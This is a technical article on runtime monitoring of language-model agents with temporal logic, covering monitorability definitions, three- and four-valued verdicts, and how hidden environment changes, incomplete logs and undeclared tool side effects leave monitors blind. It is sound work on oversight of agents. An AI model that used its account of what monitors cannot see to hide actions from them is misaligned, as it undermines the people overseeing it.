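# Monitorability of Temporal Properties When an Agent's Environment Is Only Partly Observed

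## What does a runtime monitor see of an agent and its environment?

Runtime verification checks software while it runs. A monitor checks the run against a property fixed in advance, for example that a program starts no new thread before it has finished initialising (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*). The monitor is typically a small state machine that a tool generates from the property. It reads the events of the run one by one and outputs a verdict of true, false, or, if the events so far don't settle whether the property holds, inconclusive. In the thread example, the verdict becomes permanently false if a thread starts too early and permanently true if initialisation finishes first. Until one of these happens, the verdict is inconclusive. A monitor may work online, alongside the live system, or offline, on a stored log.

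Unlike monitoring, model checking examines every execution that a model of the system allows, and does so before the system runs, so it needs a precise model. Testing, like monitoring, looks at a limited number of real executions, but a tester also chooses the inputs, which a monitor does not.

Runtime monitoring is attractive for language-model agents because it doesn't require a model of the system. In such an agent, a language model's output determines which tool runs next (a database query, a file edit, a payment), and the result goes back into the language model's input. Nobody can write down in advance everything the language model might output, but anyone with access to the log can read which calls it made. However, the log covers only the agent's calls, and the things the agent acts on can also change without a call.

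### Executions and traces

An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at each step of a run. Some, such as "this step is a call to the search tool", are about events, meaning entries in the record. Others, such as "this file is readable by everyone", are about the state of the world. An execution is everything that happens in the system and its environment, step by step, whether or not it is recorded. A trace is the sequence of recorded events, and a monitor reads only the trace.

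Much of the literature treats the two words as synonyms, as do Bollig's (2026) lecture notes, *Runtime Verification*. This causes no problem when the monitor has access to every proposition. For observers with only partial access, the notes give each observer a set of propositions it can observe and an observation function that deletes all the others from every step. Suppose a run has three steps, with p holding at the first, p and an error e at the second, and r at the third. An observer without access to e sees p, p, r, which is also what it would see in a run with no error. Bollig calls two executions indistinguishable to an observer if they produce the same observations.

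### Linear temporal logic

Monitoring a property requires stating it unambiguously, usually in linear temporal logic (LTL), which goes back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli. An LTL formula is true or false at each position in an infinite sequence of steps, and the sequence satisfies the formula if the formula is true at the first position. Besides "not" (¬), "and", "or" and "if … then" (→), LTL has operators that refer to other positions.

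| Operator | True at a step if | Agent example |
|---|---|---|
| G φ (always) | φ holds at this step and every later one | G ¬delete: the agent never deletes anything |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds at this step or some later one | F report: sooner or later the agent files its report |
| X φ (next) | φ holds at the next step | G(error → X notify): straight after an error the agent notifies the user |
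| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | ¬pay U confirm: the user confirms at some point, and no payment comes earlier |
| Y φ (previous step) | there is a previous step and φ holds at it | G(commit → Y test): every commit comes straight after a test run |
| O φ (once in the past) | φ holds at this step or some earlier one | G(delete → O approve): every deletion has an approval somewhere before it |

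Until (U) is the basic operator here. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. The formula ¬pay U confirm is false on a run where the user never confirms, even if the agent never pays. Y φ is false at the first step whatever φ is, because there is no earlier step.

Work on agents already uses formulas of this kind. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses G(search → F cite) for the rule that a citation must eventually follow every search. The deletion rule in the last row simplifies one that *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) checked against recorded agent runs. The original rule uses a richer logic with variables and time bounds, so it can require an approval within the last day for the particular object being deleted. Plain LTL has only fixed propositions, which are enough for the questions about hidden state.

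Someone has to design the translation from the log to the propositions in the formula. In one run that Kekatos and colleagues replayed, the agent called search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. Their translation drops the two calls that only read data and turns the others into an approval followed by a destructive action, so the rule raises no alarm. The translation matches keywords in tool names. On 54 tool names that they labelled by hand, it had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.84, so even propositions about recorded events are sometimes wrong in practice.

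### What an agent's log contains

Elkoussy and Perez record each step as a tuple of the tool's name, the arguments, the result, and the call's position in the sequence. The industry's format is close to this. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a registry of standard fields for logging generative AI systems, has entries for the tool's name and the call's identifier, arguments, and result "if any and if execution was successful". It also includes a warning that arguments and results may contain sensitive information, which gives operators a reason to leave them out. Kekatos and colleagues add the user's and assistant's messages to the trace but leave out the model's internal reasoning.

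Kekatos and colleagues audited three public collections of agent runs (AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge, all built for research on agent security or safety). The collections gave the order of the calls, but had no real time stamps and no structured record of the environment's state. A live deployment may well log the time, so the missing state is the harder problem. Their proposed twelve-field format would address it by recording state_before and state_after for every event. If the state after one call differed from the state before the next, a reader would know that something had changed the environment between the calls.

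Without such fields, a trace contains information about the environment only where a tool returned some. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes tool results as snapshots and defines an earlier result as stale if reading the same resource now would return something else. By that definition, nobody can tell from a result alone whether it is still fresh. Finding out requires another read or a notice from whatever changed the resource.

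Recording at a lower level helps with part of this. According to *ExecWeave* (2026), agent-framework logs contain what an integration point reported and can omit effects below that point. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a similar gap in commercial agent-tracing products, which miss actions outside the agent's own process. Tools that log system calls record those actions but lose their connection to the agent's task. No recorder on the agent's machine, at any level, records a change that someone makes to a remote database from another machine.

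### Changes that leave no event

A hidden change is a change in the environment's state that produces no event in the trace. The cause is often another user. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an agent that maintains a web shop reads a configuration file that sets free shipping for orders of 100 or more. Someone then edits the file to lower the threshold to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent answers that the order does not qualify. This answer is wrong, but the trace contains only a correct read and an answer that follows from it.

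Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, studied the same thing at scale under the name "silent environment drift". In their opening example, an agent looks up a friend's phone number, finds the matching payment account and stores it. The number later passes to a different person, no message or log entry marks the change, and the next payment goes to a stranger. Their benchmark altered the databases behind 700 such tasks halfway through a series of episodes. The success rate of agents that relied on stored notes fell from 0.834 to 0.184, and these agents took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target. Agents with no memory, which had to look everything up again, took one such action. Because the experimenters deliberately changed the records that mattered, the figures measure how much harm a hidden change can do, not how often one occurs.

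A background job has the same effect with no second person involved. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone in which messages arrive and scheduled updates run whether or not the agent does anything. The clock keeps running while the language model generates its output, so the world can change between when the agent reads something and when it acts. The simulator logs every event, but the agent receives only those that a notification policy selects, by default the high-priority ones. A monitor attached to the simulator's log would therefore see the full execution, while one attached to the agent's input and output would see only a trace containing some of the events. Outside a simulation, there is usually no complete log to monitor.

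The agent's own call can also cause a change that the monitor misses, if the tool does more than its description says. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard through which agents find and call tools.) One tool's description mentions only that it saves generated code to a file, but the tool also changes the file's access permissions. A monitor built from the description would treat the call as a plain save, though a designer who had read the code could allow for the permission change. The paper's automated checker found 1,907 tools whose description and code disagree, and classed 24.8% of these as having undeclared side effects, which is roughly 470 tools, or about one in forty of all those checked. This class also includes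 heavy resource use and data leaks, so the share of tools that make undeclared changes to stored state is smaller.

### The storage bucket

For example, an agent might work with a storage bucket, which is a container for files on a cloud service. The bucket is either private or public, and anyone on the internet can read it while it is public. The proposition pub is true at a step if the bucket is public at that step, but pub does not appear in the trace.

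Each step records exactly one event, from a list of six:

- open: the agent makes the bucket public, so pub is true at that step;
- close: the agent makes it private, so pub is false at that step;
- upload: the agent puts a file into the bucket;
- check-public: the agent queries the bucket's status and the answer is "public";
- check-private: the agent queries the status and the answer is "private";
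- other: the agent does something unrelated.

Checks are accurate, so `pub` is true at every `check-public` event and false at every `check-private` event. At `upload` and `other` events, `pub` can be either true or false. Other people, scheduled jobs and tools can also make the bucket public or private without producing an event.

The example deliberately makes the monitor's task easier. Every step leaves an event, so a reader can count the steps, which corresponds to what Bollig calls synchronous observation. If the bucket could change over an unknown number of unrecorded steps, the reader would know less. The recorded actions also do what their names suggest, which real tools do not guarantee. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) lists cases where a server returns a success message although the tool failed. If a close action failed this way, the bucket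 would stay public while the log showed a success. The example excludes such faults, so any remaining difficulty comes only from the hidden changes.

Here are two executions of four steps each.

| Step | Recorded event | pub in execution 1 | pub in execution 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | close | false | false |
| 2 | check-private | false | false |
| 3 | upload | false | true |
| 4 | check-private | false | false |

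In the second execution, a colleague opens the bucket just after the first check and closes it just before the second. The column of recorded events is the same for both executions, so they are indistinguishable.

Three properties of the bucket are of interest.

- Property A is G ¬pub: the bucket is never public.
- Property B is G(upload → ¬pub): no upload goes into a public bucket.
- Property C is G(upload → Y check-private): every upload comes straight after a check that found the bucket private.

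A concerns only the environment's state, not the agent's actions. B relates a recorded event to that state, and is probably close to what the owner of the files wants at the moment of each upload. C concerns only recorded events. An engineer might put C into a procedure as a practical stand-in for B, and an agent that follows it is behaving with reasonable care. Still, step 3 of the second execution violates B (and A), even though the uploads in both executions comply with C. C can also be violated when nothing bad happens, for instance when the agent's first step is an upload into a private bucket.

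Which of A, B and C a reader can decide from the trace may depend on which events have occurred so far, who else can change the bucket and how often, and whether the log is reliable.

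## When do the events seen so far settle a property?

Even a monitor that observes everything may have to wait before it can give a verdict. To isolate this difficulty, we can suppose for now that the trace also records pub at every step, so that trace and execution coincide. Standard monitoring tacitly makes the same assumption. As Ferrando and Malvone point out in *Runtime Verification with Imperfect Information through Indistinguishability Relations*, it treats a proposition that is absent from an event as false, which is correct only if the proposition would have been recorded had it been true. With a complete record, only the future is unknown. At any moment the monitor has a finite prefix of the infinite sequence that an LTL formula describes.

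### Three verdicts

A monitor that can output only "true" or "false" has to give a verdict even when the events seen so far don't settle the property. Suppose the bucket has been private for ten steps and the property is A (the bucket is never public). The verdict "true" would be wrong if someone made the bucket public at step eleven, and "false" would be wrong if nobody ever did.

Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts. Their logic, LTL3, has the same formulas as LTL but gives each formula a value on a finite prefix. Write u for the prefix, σ for an infinite continuation, uσ for the two joined together, and ⊨ for "satisfies". The verdict on a formula φ after u, written [u ⊨ φ], is

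- true if uσ ⊨ φ for every infinite σ;
- false if uσ ⊨ φ for no infinite σ;
- ? (inconclusive) otherwise, so if some continuations satisfy φ and others don't.

The definition covers every continuation that the list of events allows, however implausible. For A, the verdict is ? while the bucket stays private and false from the first public step. The verdict is never true, because every prefix has a continuation in which someone makes the bucket public. B and C behave the same way. For F upload, the verdict is ? until the first upload and true from then on, and it is never false.

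*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) states the two demands that lead to this definition. Impartiality requires that if the verdict is true, every infinite continuation satisfies φ, and that if it is false, none does, so later events can never overturn a true or false verdict. A monitor that always outputs ? is impartial but useless. Anticipation requires the converse, that the verdict be true once every continuation satisfies φ and false once none does. Together the two demands fix the verdict on every prefix.

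Anticipation requires more than working through a formula one step at a time. *Teaching Runtime Verification* (Leucker, 2013) gives the example XXX false, which no sequence of events can satisfy. A step-by-step monitor needs three events to reach "false", whereas an anticipatory monitor outputs it before the first event.

Sensible rules can be violated jointly while the verdict on each is still inconclusive. Suppose an agent must cite something after every search, G(search → F cite), and must not cite anything after its report, G(report → G ¬cite). The agent searches and then files its report without citing anything. Each rule is still inconclusive, but no continuation satisfies both, so the verdict on their conjunction is already false. Someone who runs one monitor per rule and combines the outputs will miss this. For the same reason, the verdict on a formula can't in general be calculated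 from the verdicts on its parts.

Once the verdict is true or false, later events cannot change it. Suppose the verdict after u is true, and let v be any finite sequence of events that follows. For every infinite continuation σ of uv, the sequence uvσ also extends u, so it satisfies φ. The verdict after uv is therefore also true. The argument for false is the same. A monitor can therefore stop as soon as it outputs either verdict.

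### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

A prefix is good if every infinite continuation of it satisfies the property, and bad if every infinite continuation violates it. The terms come from a 2001 paper by Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi. LTL3 gives true on exactly the good prefixes and false on exactly the bad ones, so an LTL3 monitor reports true or false at the shortest good or bad prefix of the run, if there is one.

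Some monitoring tools detect only the bad prefixes that Kupferman and Vardi call informative. Roughly, a bad prefix is informative if unfolding the formula step by step along it is enough to show the violation. The result therefore depends on how the formula is written. For example, G(¬upload ∨ F false) means the same as G ¬upload, because F false never holds. The first upload makes the prefix bad, but F false still has to be refuted, and no finite number of unfolding steps can refute an "eventually". Bauer and colleagues use a formula of this form to show that no continuation becomes informative, so such a tool would never report the violation.

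A prefix is ugly if no finite continuation makes it good or bad. The property GF check-private, for example, holds when checks find the bucket private infinitely often. After any finite number of events, such checks might still recur forever or stop forever, so every prefix is ugly for this property, including the empty one.

A run can also start out decidable and become ugly, as with X check-private ∨ GF check-private. If the second event is check-private, the prefix is good. If it is anything else, only the GF part can still make the formula true, and the prefix is ugly. The LTL3 verdict is ? after the first event and stays ? if the second event is not check-private, but waiting for a verdict makes sense only in the first case. A tool can distinguish these cases by checking whether the monitor can still reach a state with output true or false. Whether a property with ugly prefixes counts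 as monitorable depends on the definition of monitorability.

### Building the monitor

The definition of LTL3 refers to infinitely many infinite continuations, so a monitor can't apply it directly. The construction by Bauer and colleagues converts the formula into a small state machine before monitoring starts. One such formula, ¬upload U check-private, requires that a check finds the bucket private at some point and that no upload happens before then.

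1. **Negate the formula.** The negation holds if an upload comes before the first check-private, or if check-private never occurs.

2. **Build a Büchi automaton for each.** A Büchi automaton is a finite graph of states with transitions labelled by events. It accepts an infinite sequence if some path along that sequence visits an accepting state infinitely often. The automaton for the formula, P, starts in a state p0. There it loops on every event except upload and check-private. The event check-private leads to p1, which is accepting and loops on everything. From p0 there is no transition for upload, so P gets stuck on an early upload. The automaton for the negation, N, starts in n0 and loops on the same four events. An upload leads to n1, which loops on everything, and check-private leads nowhere. Both n0 and n1 are accepting, because a run that waits forever also violates the formula.

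3. **Check each state for emptiness.** The question for each state is whether the automaton, started there, accepts any infinite sequence at all. It does if a path from that state leads to a cycle through an accepting state, which an algorithm can test in time linear in the size of the automaton. All four states pass.

4. **Turn the Büchi automata into finite automata.** The states and transitions stay the same, but each automaton now reads finite prefixes, and it accepts a prefix that can end in a state that passed the check. P then accepts exactly the prefixes with at least one satisfying continuation, and N those with at least one violating continuation.

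5. **Determinise.** In general, a state may have several transitions for the same event. The deterministic version removes the choice by keeping track of the set of all states the automaton could be in. P and N have no such choices, so this step only adds a dead state to each, for the events on which it gets stuck.

6. **Form the product and assign outputs.** The monitor runs both automata side by side. It outputs false if P rejects the prefix, true if N rejects it, and ? if both accept it. They can't both reject, because every prefix has continuations and each of these either satisfies the formula or violates it. A standard algorithm then merges equivalent states.

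The monitor for the example has three states. It starts in a state with output ?, moves to "false" on upload and to "true" on check-private, and stays where it is on the other four events. It never leaves "true" or "false". Here are its verdicts on three traces.

| Trace | Before any event | After event 1 | After event 2 | After event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close, check-private, upload | ? | ? | true | true |
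| other, upload, check-private | ? | ? | false | false |
| open, check-public, close | ? | ? | ? | ? |

On the first trace, the verdict would remain true even if the agent then uploaded a hundred files without another check, because the formula restricts only what happens before the first successful check. An operator who wants a check before every upload needs property C, whose verdict on this trace is ? throughout.

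In the worst case, the monitor for a formula of length n has 2^(2^O(n)) states. Building the Büchi automata can cause one exponential blow-up, and determinising them can cause another. Kupferman and Vardi proved a matching lower bound, so any construction of a single deterministic monitor has this growth for some formulas. A tool can avoid the second blow-up by skipping determinisation and updating the set of possible states during the run, but it then does more work per event.

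The worst case seems to be rare in practice. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a survey of real specifications. For 54 of them, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula, and each monitor was smaller than the two Büchi automata it came from. Each of the other 43 monitors had a single state with output ?, so it could never reach a verdict.

### Provisional verdicts

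Many useful properties have such a one-state monitor. The citation rule of Elkoussy and Perez, G(search → F cite), has the form G(a → F b), where every request a needs a later response b. Any prefix can continue with citations forever, which satisfies the rule, or with searches forever, which violates it. The LTL3 verdict is therefore always ?, even though an operator would like to know whether a search still lacks a citation.

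Bauer and colleagues add this information in a four-valued logic called RV-LTL. If LTL3 gives true or false, RV-LTL gives the same verdict. Otherwise, it evaluates the formula as if the trace ended at the current step and labels the result "presumably true" or "presumably false". Under that assumption, F φ is false if φ has not occurred by the last step, and G φ is true if φ has held at every step. For the trace (search, other, cite, search), the citation rule is presumably false after the first two events, presumably true after the third, and presumably false again after the fourth.

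The word "presumably" is misleading because the definition includes no estimate of what the system is likely to do. An agent that has cited something after each of its last thousand searches gets "presumably false" immediately after the next search, just like an agent that has never cited anything. Property A is "presumably true" after a single private step. A provisional verdict can change any number of times, and a request that has waited for a week gets the same verdict as one made a second ago. *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, an earlier version of the work by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, used "possibly" instead, which suggests less confidence. For the citation rule, the safest reading of "presumably false" is that a citation is still due. A system that blocked the agent on this verdict would stop it after every search, before it could cite anything.

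Formulas that are equivalent in ordinary LTL can also get different provisional verdicts. For example, ¬X upload and X ¬upload both mean that the next event is not an upload. If the trace stops after one event, there is no next step, so every formula that starts with X is false there. RV-LTL therefore gives "presumably true" for ¬X upload and "presumably false" for X ¬upload. Bauer and colleagues accept this because they want a formula and its negation to always have opposite verdicts, whereas LTL3 can give ? for both. They also provide a weak version of X, which is true at the last step, so that an engineer can choose either meaning.

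### When the run has ended

Once a run is over, it has no continuations, so two verdicts are enough. The usual logic for this case is LTLf, which evaluates LTL formulas on finite sequences. "Always" means up to and including the last step, "eventually" means by the last step, and X φ is false at the last step.

Some formulas change their meaning on finite sequences. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, show that GF p and FG p become equivalent. On an infinite sequence, GF p means that p holds infinitely often, and FG p means that p holds permanently from some point on. On a finite sequence, both mean that p holds at the last step. The formula G(a → F b) still expresses request and response, but it now requires every request to get its response before the run ends.

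The table compares the three semantics.

| Property | Trace so far | LTL3 | RV-LTL | LTLf, if the run ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(search → F cite) | search, cite | ? | presumably true | true |
| G(search → F cite) | search, cite, search | ? | presumably false | false |
| ¬upload U check-private | open, close | ? | presumably false | false |
| G ¬pub | two steps, bucket private | ? | presumably true | true |

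In the third row, the agent uploaded nothing but still violated the property, just as a run without a confirmation violates ¬pay U confirm. This makes little difference while the run is open, but it produces a false alarm at the end. If the designer wants to permit runs without any upload, the formula should be (¬upload U check-private) ∨ G ¬upload.

A monitor can also assume from the start that the run will end. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) does this for business processes, such as handling an order, where each case is expected to reach a final state. It also uses four verdicts. A property is temporarily true if the trace satisfies it now but some finite continuation would violate it, and permanently true if the trace satisfies it now and no continuation would violate it. Temporarily false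 and permanently false are defined the same way, with satisfaction and violation swapped. A temporary verdict can change to any of the other three, and when the run ends, the current truth value becomes final.

This also simplifies the construction, which needs only one deterministic finite automaton for the formula and no Büchi automata. Each state is labelled with whether it is accepting and whether it can reach a state of the opposite kind. The automaton for the citation rule has two states, "nothing pending" (accepting) and "citation pending" (not accepting). Each can reach the other, so both verdicts are temporary for as long as the agent keeps running.

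Most agent runs are more like these business cases than like the servers and controllers that infinite sequences naturally model. An agent finishes its task, reaches a step limit, or stops when the user closes the session. Once the run ends, the citation rule, which LTL3 never decides, has a definite verdict. That is too late to prevent a violation, so a developer can have the system query the monitor just before the agent delivers its final answer and send the agent back to work if a citation is still pending.

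This works only if the log marks the end of the run. When new events stop appearing, the agent may have crashed or may be waiting for a person's approval. If a user can resume a closed session, a verdict given at closing may still change, since the missing citation may come after the session resumes.

The agent's environment also continues after the run ends. When the agent stops, the LTLf verdict on A may be true, meaning the bucket was never public during the run. But the bucket still exists, and someone can make it public the next day. If the owner wants it never to be public, even after the run, the completed run is only a prefix of the relevant execution, and the verdict on A is still inconclusive.

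## Which properties can be monitored when every event is seen?

The monitor for GF check-private never gives a verdict, so it isn't worth running. The monitor for X check-private ∨ GF check-private gives a verdict only on some runs. Researchers call a property monitorable if monitoring it can be useful, but they disagree about how useful it has to be.

Most papers follow Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart in calling a property monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes, meaning that every finite prefix has a finite continuation that is good or bad. According to Bollig, this classical theory assumes that the observer sees every proposition, the property is an LTL formula, and the system may produce any sequence of events.

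### Safety and co-safety

A property is a safety property if every infinite sequence that violates it has a bad prefix. It is a co-safety property (sometimes called a "guarantee property") if every infinite sequence that satisfies it has a good prefix. The negation of a safety property is therefore a co-safety property, and vice versa.

Properties A, B and C of the storage bucket are safety properties, because a single step can violate each of them. The formula ¬upload U check-private is a co-safety property, because it becomes permanently true at the first successful check. It isn't a safety property, because a run that waits forever violates it without producing a bad prefix.

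Every safety property is monitorable, because no prefix u is ugly. If all infinite continuations of u satisfy the property, u is good. Otherwise some continuation violates it, and by the definition of safety the violating sequence has a bad prefix x. If x is longer than u, it is a continuation of u with the verdict false. If not, u starts with x and is therefore bad itself. The same argument works for co-safety properties with satisfaction and violation swapped.

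The table applies these definitions to eight formulas. It assumes that any combination of p, r, a and b can hold at any step.

| Formula | Safety | Co-safety | Monitorable | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G p | yes | no | yes | The first step without p makes the prefix bad. Until then p can still fail, so no prefix is good. |
| F p | no | yes | yes | The first p makes the prefix good. Until then p can still come, so no prefix is bad. |
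| X p | yes | yes | yes | The second step settles it either way. |
| GF p | no | no | no | Any prefix can continue with p forever or without p forever. |
| FG p | no | no | no | The same two continuations are always possible. |
| p U r | no | yes | yes | An r with p at every earlier step makes the prefix good. A run with p forever and no r violates it without a bad prefix. |
| F p ∨ G r | no | no | yes | One p makes any prefix good. A run with r forever and no p satisfies it without a good prefix, and a run with neither violates it without a bad one. |
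| G(a → F b) | no | no | no | Any prefix can continue with b forever, or with a forever and no b. |

As F p ∨ G r shows, a property can be monitorable without being a safety or co-safety property.

The table also shows that some liveness properties are monitorable and others aren't. A liveness property demands that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite prefix has a continuation that satisfies the property, so a liveness property has no bad prefixes. F p and GF p are both liveness properties, but only F p is monitorable, because it has good prefixes. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) states that no liveness property without good prefixes is monitorable, and that many properties engineers routinely verify by model checking are of this type. This is why so many of the surveyed formulas for which Bauer and colleagues built monitors can never get a verdict.

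### Competing definitions

The formal study of the question began in 2006, when Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks defined monitorability relative to what the monitor has already seen. A property is monitorable after a finite prefix s if some finite continuation of s is good or bad. For example, (open ∧ F close) ∨ FG other holds if the agent opens the bucket at the first step and later closes it, or if from some point on it does only unrelated work. If the first event is open, the property is monitorable after it, because a later close would settle it. If the first event is anything else, the property is not monitorable, because only FG other can still make it true and no finite number of events can settle whether FG other holds.

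A definition for the property alone has to say which prefixes must satisfy the condition. Classical monitorability requires the condition to hold after every prefix. Weak monitorability requires it to hold after only some prefix, so one good or bad prefix is enough. The bucket formula above is weakly but not classically monitorable. Later authors often credit Pnueli and Zaks with the "every prefix" reading. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties*, think the "some prefix" reading is closer to the original intent, since Pnueli and Zaks call a property non-monitorable only if no prefix makes it monitorable.

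The classical definition is attractive because a verdict remains possible for as long as the monitor runs. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) also prove, in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, that any finite Boolean combination of classically monitorable properties is classically monitorable. Negation only swaps good and bad prefixes. For a conjunction P ∧ Q, any prefix can be extended until P has a verdict. If that verdict is false, the conjunction is false too. If it is true, the prefix can be extended further until Q has a verdict, which then decides the conjunction. Disjunction follows from negation and conjunction.

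Combining infinitely many monitorable properties can produce one that is not monitorable. For example, "at least i uploads" is monitorable for every number i, but the conjunction of all these properties is GF upload, which means that uploads never stop.

However, the classical definition is weak because it requires only that a verdict be possible. Amjad and colleagues show how to make any property monitorable by adding a new event and letting the property also hold whenever that event occurs. For example, GF check-private ∨ F shutdown is monitorable because adding a shutdown to any prefix makes it good. But the monitor still can't determine whether the checks continue, and it outputs ? forever if nobody shuts the agent down.

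The argument for weak monitorability is that the classical definition excludes properties that can still be usefully monitored. If one path leads to an ugly prefix, a monitor may still reach a verdict on all the others. Peled and Havelund, in *Refining the Safety–Liveness Classification of Temporal Properties According to Monitorability* (2019), propose monitoring such properties and stopping once the prefix is ugly. One drawback is that the conjunction of two weakly monitorable properties may not be weakly monitorable. For example, GF b ∨ X a and GF b ∨ X ¬a are both weakly monitorable, because the second event can make either of them true. Their conjunction is equivalent to GF b, which has no good or bad prefixes.

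Other authors use a much stricter definition, which requires the monitor to detect every violation. Aceto and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that has three events, failure (f), success (s) and recovery (r), and the property G¬f ∧ F s: failure never occurs, and success eventually does. Any prefix without a failure can be extended with one, which makes it bad, so the property is classically monitorable. But an endless run of recoveries violates the property without ever having a bad prefix, because success could still come later, so a monitor can't detect the violation. A monitor also can't confirm every satisfaction. If one success is followed by recoveries forever, the property holds, but a failure remains possible at every step. Authors such as Fred Schneider, or Mahesh Viswanathan and Moonzoo Kim, identify monitorable properties with safety properties or some subset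 of them, so G¬f ∧ F s is not monitorable under their definitions.

In practice, the monitor for this property detects every failure but never a missing success. Calling the property monitorable therefore doesn't mean that the monitor will detect every violation. Running a separate monitor for F s helps, because it at least reports when success has arrived.

Whether to use the stricter definition depends on what the monitor is for. Aceto and colleagues argue that a monitor has to identify every violation if it checks input from an untrusted supplier before it reaches a critical component. If the monitor is a best-effort attempt to find bugs, weaker guarantees can suffice. Tool builders mostly prefer the strict definition. Havelund and Peled (2023) write in *Monitorability for Runtime Verification* that it is common practice to concentrate on safety properties because their violations can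 always be detected in finite time. Kim and Viswanathan also require computability and admit only recursively enumerable safety properties. For LTL this requirement changes nothing, because a program can construct the monitor for any formula.

If the monitor must instead detect every satisfaction, the monitorable properties are exactly the co-safety properties. This requirement suits cases where something, such as permission to continue, depends on a "true" verdict.

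Few properties are both safety and co-safety. A property that is both gets a verdict on every run, and Peled and Havelund show that in LTL such a property needs no temporal operator except X. They arrange all prefixes that don't yet have a verdict in a tree. Each prefix has finitely many one-step continuations, so an infinite tree would contain an infinite path, which would be a run without a verdict. Since every run gets a verdict, the tree must be finite, and there is a fixed number of steps after which every run has its verdict. "The agent's second call is a status check" is both safety and co-safety, but hardly any rule meant to hold for a whole session is.

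### A spectrum of guarantees

Aceto and colleagues object that most definitions of monitorability describe properties but leave open what the monitor will do. They propose to start from the monitor instead of choosing among those definitions. A monitor reads a growing prefix of a run and may accept or reject the run, but it can't retract its verdict. It must be sound, which means that it never accepts a run that violates the property or rejects one that satisfies it. Beyond soundness, an engineer can require more or less of the monitor, and stricter requirements leave fewer properties monitorable.

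| Guarantee besides soundness | Properties that allow it | Example that fails the next row |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | GF p |
| Some run gets a verdict | Weakly monitorable | X p ∨ GF p |
| After every prefix, a verdict is still possible | Classically monitorable | G¬f ∧ F s |
| Every violation gets a verdict, or every satisfaction does | Safety or co-safety | G p |
| Every run gets a verdict | Both safety and co-safety | |

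As the top row shows, a monitor that always outputs ? is sound for every property, so a tool can be sound without ever reaching a conclusive verdict.

It would be easy to dismiss all this as a quarrel over a word, but the confusion has led to errors.

 

Yliès Falcone, Jean-Claude Fernandez and Laurent Mounier proposed a definition that they believed covered exactly the safety and co-safety properties. It requires a monitor to give finite runs that satisfy the property different verdicts from finite runs that violate it. As Aceto and colleagues point out, no finite run satisfies GF s, so there are no runs to tell apart and the condition holds automatically. GF s therefore counts as monitorable, although no sound monitor can reach a verdict on it.

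Papers also define "strong monitorability" differently. Amjad and colleagues use it to mean that every run gets a verdict, which is the bottom row of the table, while *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the classical definition.

Amjad and colleagues relate several of these definitions to a single set, the infinite sequences that never get a verdict because none of their prefixes is good or bad. For G p, this set contains only the sequences in which p holds at every step. A property is weakly monitorable if some sequence lies outside the set. It is classically monitorable if no finite prefix has all its infinite continuations inside the set. Every run gets a verdict if the set is empty. Amjad and colleagues checked their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle.

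This description comes from topology, where Volker Diekert and Martin Leucker first gave it for the classical definition. Two sequences are close if they agree on a long prefix. Co-safety properties are then the open sets, since every sequence that satisfies one has a prefix whose continuations all satisfy it too. The sequences without a verdict form the property's boundary. *A Topological Framework for Finite Behavioural Observations and Verification* (Achilleos and Kyriakou, 2026) extends the link to other kinds of finite observation, such as observations of which choices a process has at each point. For each kind that generates a topology in the same way, the properties that an observer can confirm are exactly the open sets, so they depend on what the observations contain.

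All of this assumes that runs go on forever. Aceto and colleagues also allow runs that stop without notice. In that setting, a monitor can reach a verdict on every run only if the property is true of every run or false of every run. A run may end before its first event, so a complete monitor has to give its verdict before it sees any events. That verdict is final, so it applies to every run. This problem doesn't arise when the log marks the end of each run, as LTLf assumes.

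### Which verdicts are still possible?

An operator may care a lot whether a monitor can output "false" or only "true", but the definitions so far mostly treat the two alike. Peled and Havelund separate them by asking whether the runs that violate a property always, sometimes or never have a bad prefix, and whether the runs that satisfy it always, sometimes or never have a good prefix. This gives nine classes, each with an example here.

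| | Satisfaction always shows | Satisfaction sometimes shows | Satisfaction never shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Violation always shows** | X p | p ∨ G q | G p |
| **Violation sometimes shows** | p ∧ F q | (p ∨ GF p) ∧ X q | F p ∧ G q |
| **Violation never shows** | F p | G p ∨ F q | GF p |

The top row contains the safety properties, the bottom row the liveness properties, and the left column the co-safety properties. The right column contains what Peled and Havelund call "morbidity" properties, whose negations are liveness properties. They added the middle cell, which they named "quaestio", because none of the four older classes covers it. Only the constant properties true and false fit more than one cell.

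The rule about failure and success, G¬f ∧ F s, has the same form as F p ∧ G q. Its cell is more specific than the word "monitorable" because it shows that a monitor can detect some violations but can never confirm satisfaction.

The five cells in the top row and left column contain only classically monitorable properties, and the cell of GF p contains none. The other three cells contain both kinds. For example, F p ∧ G q is monitorable, but GF p ∧ X q, from the same cell, is not, because once q has held at the second step, only GF p is left to decide. So the nine classes don't replace the classical definition, which also depends on where in a run the verdicts remain possible.

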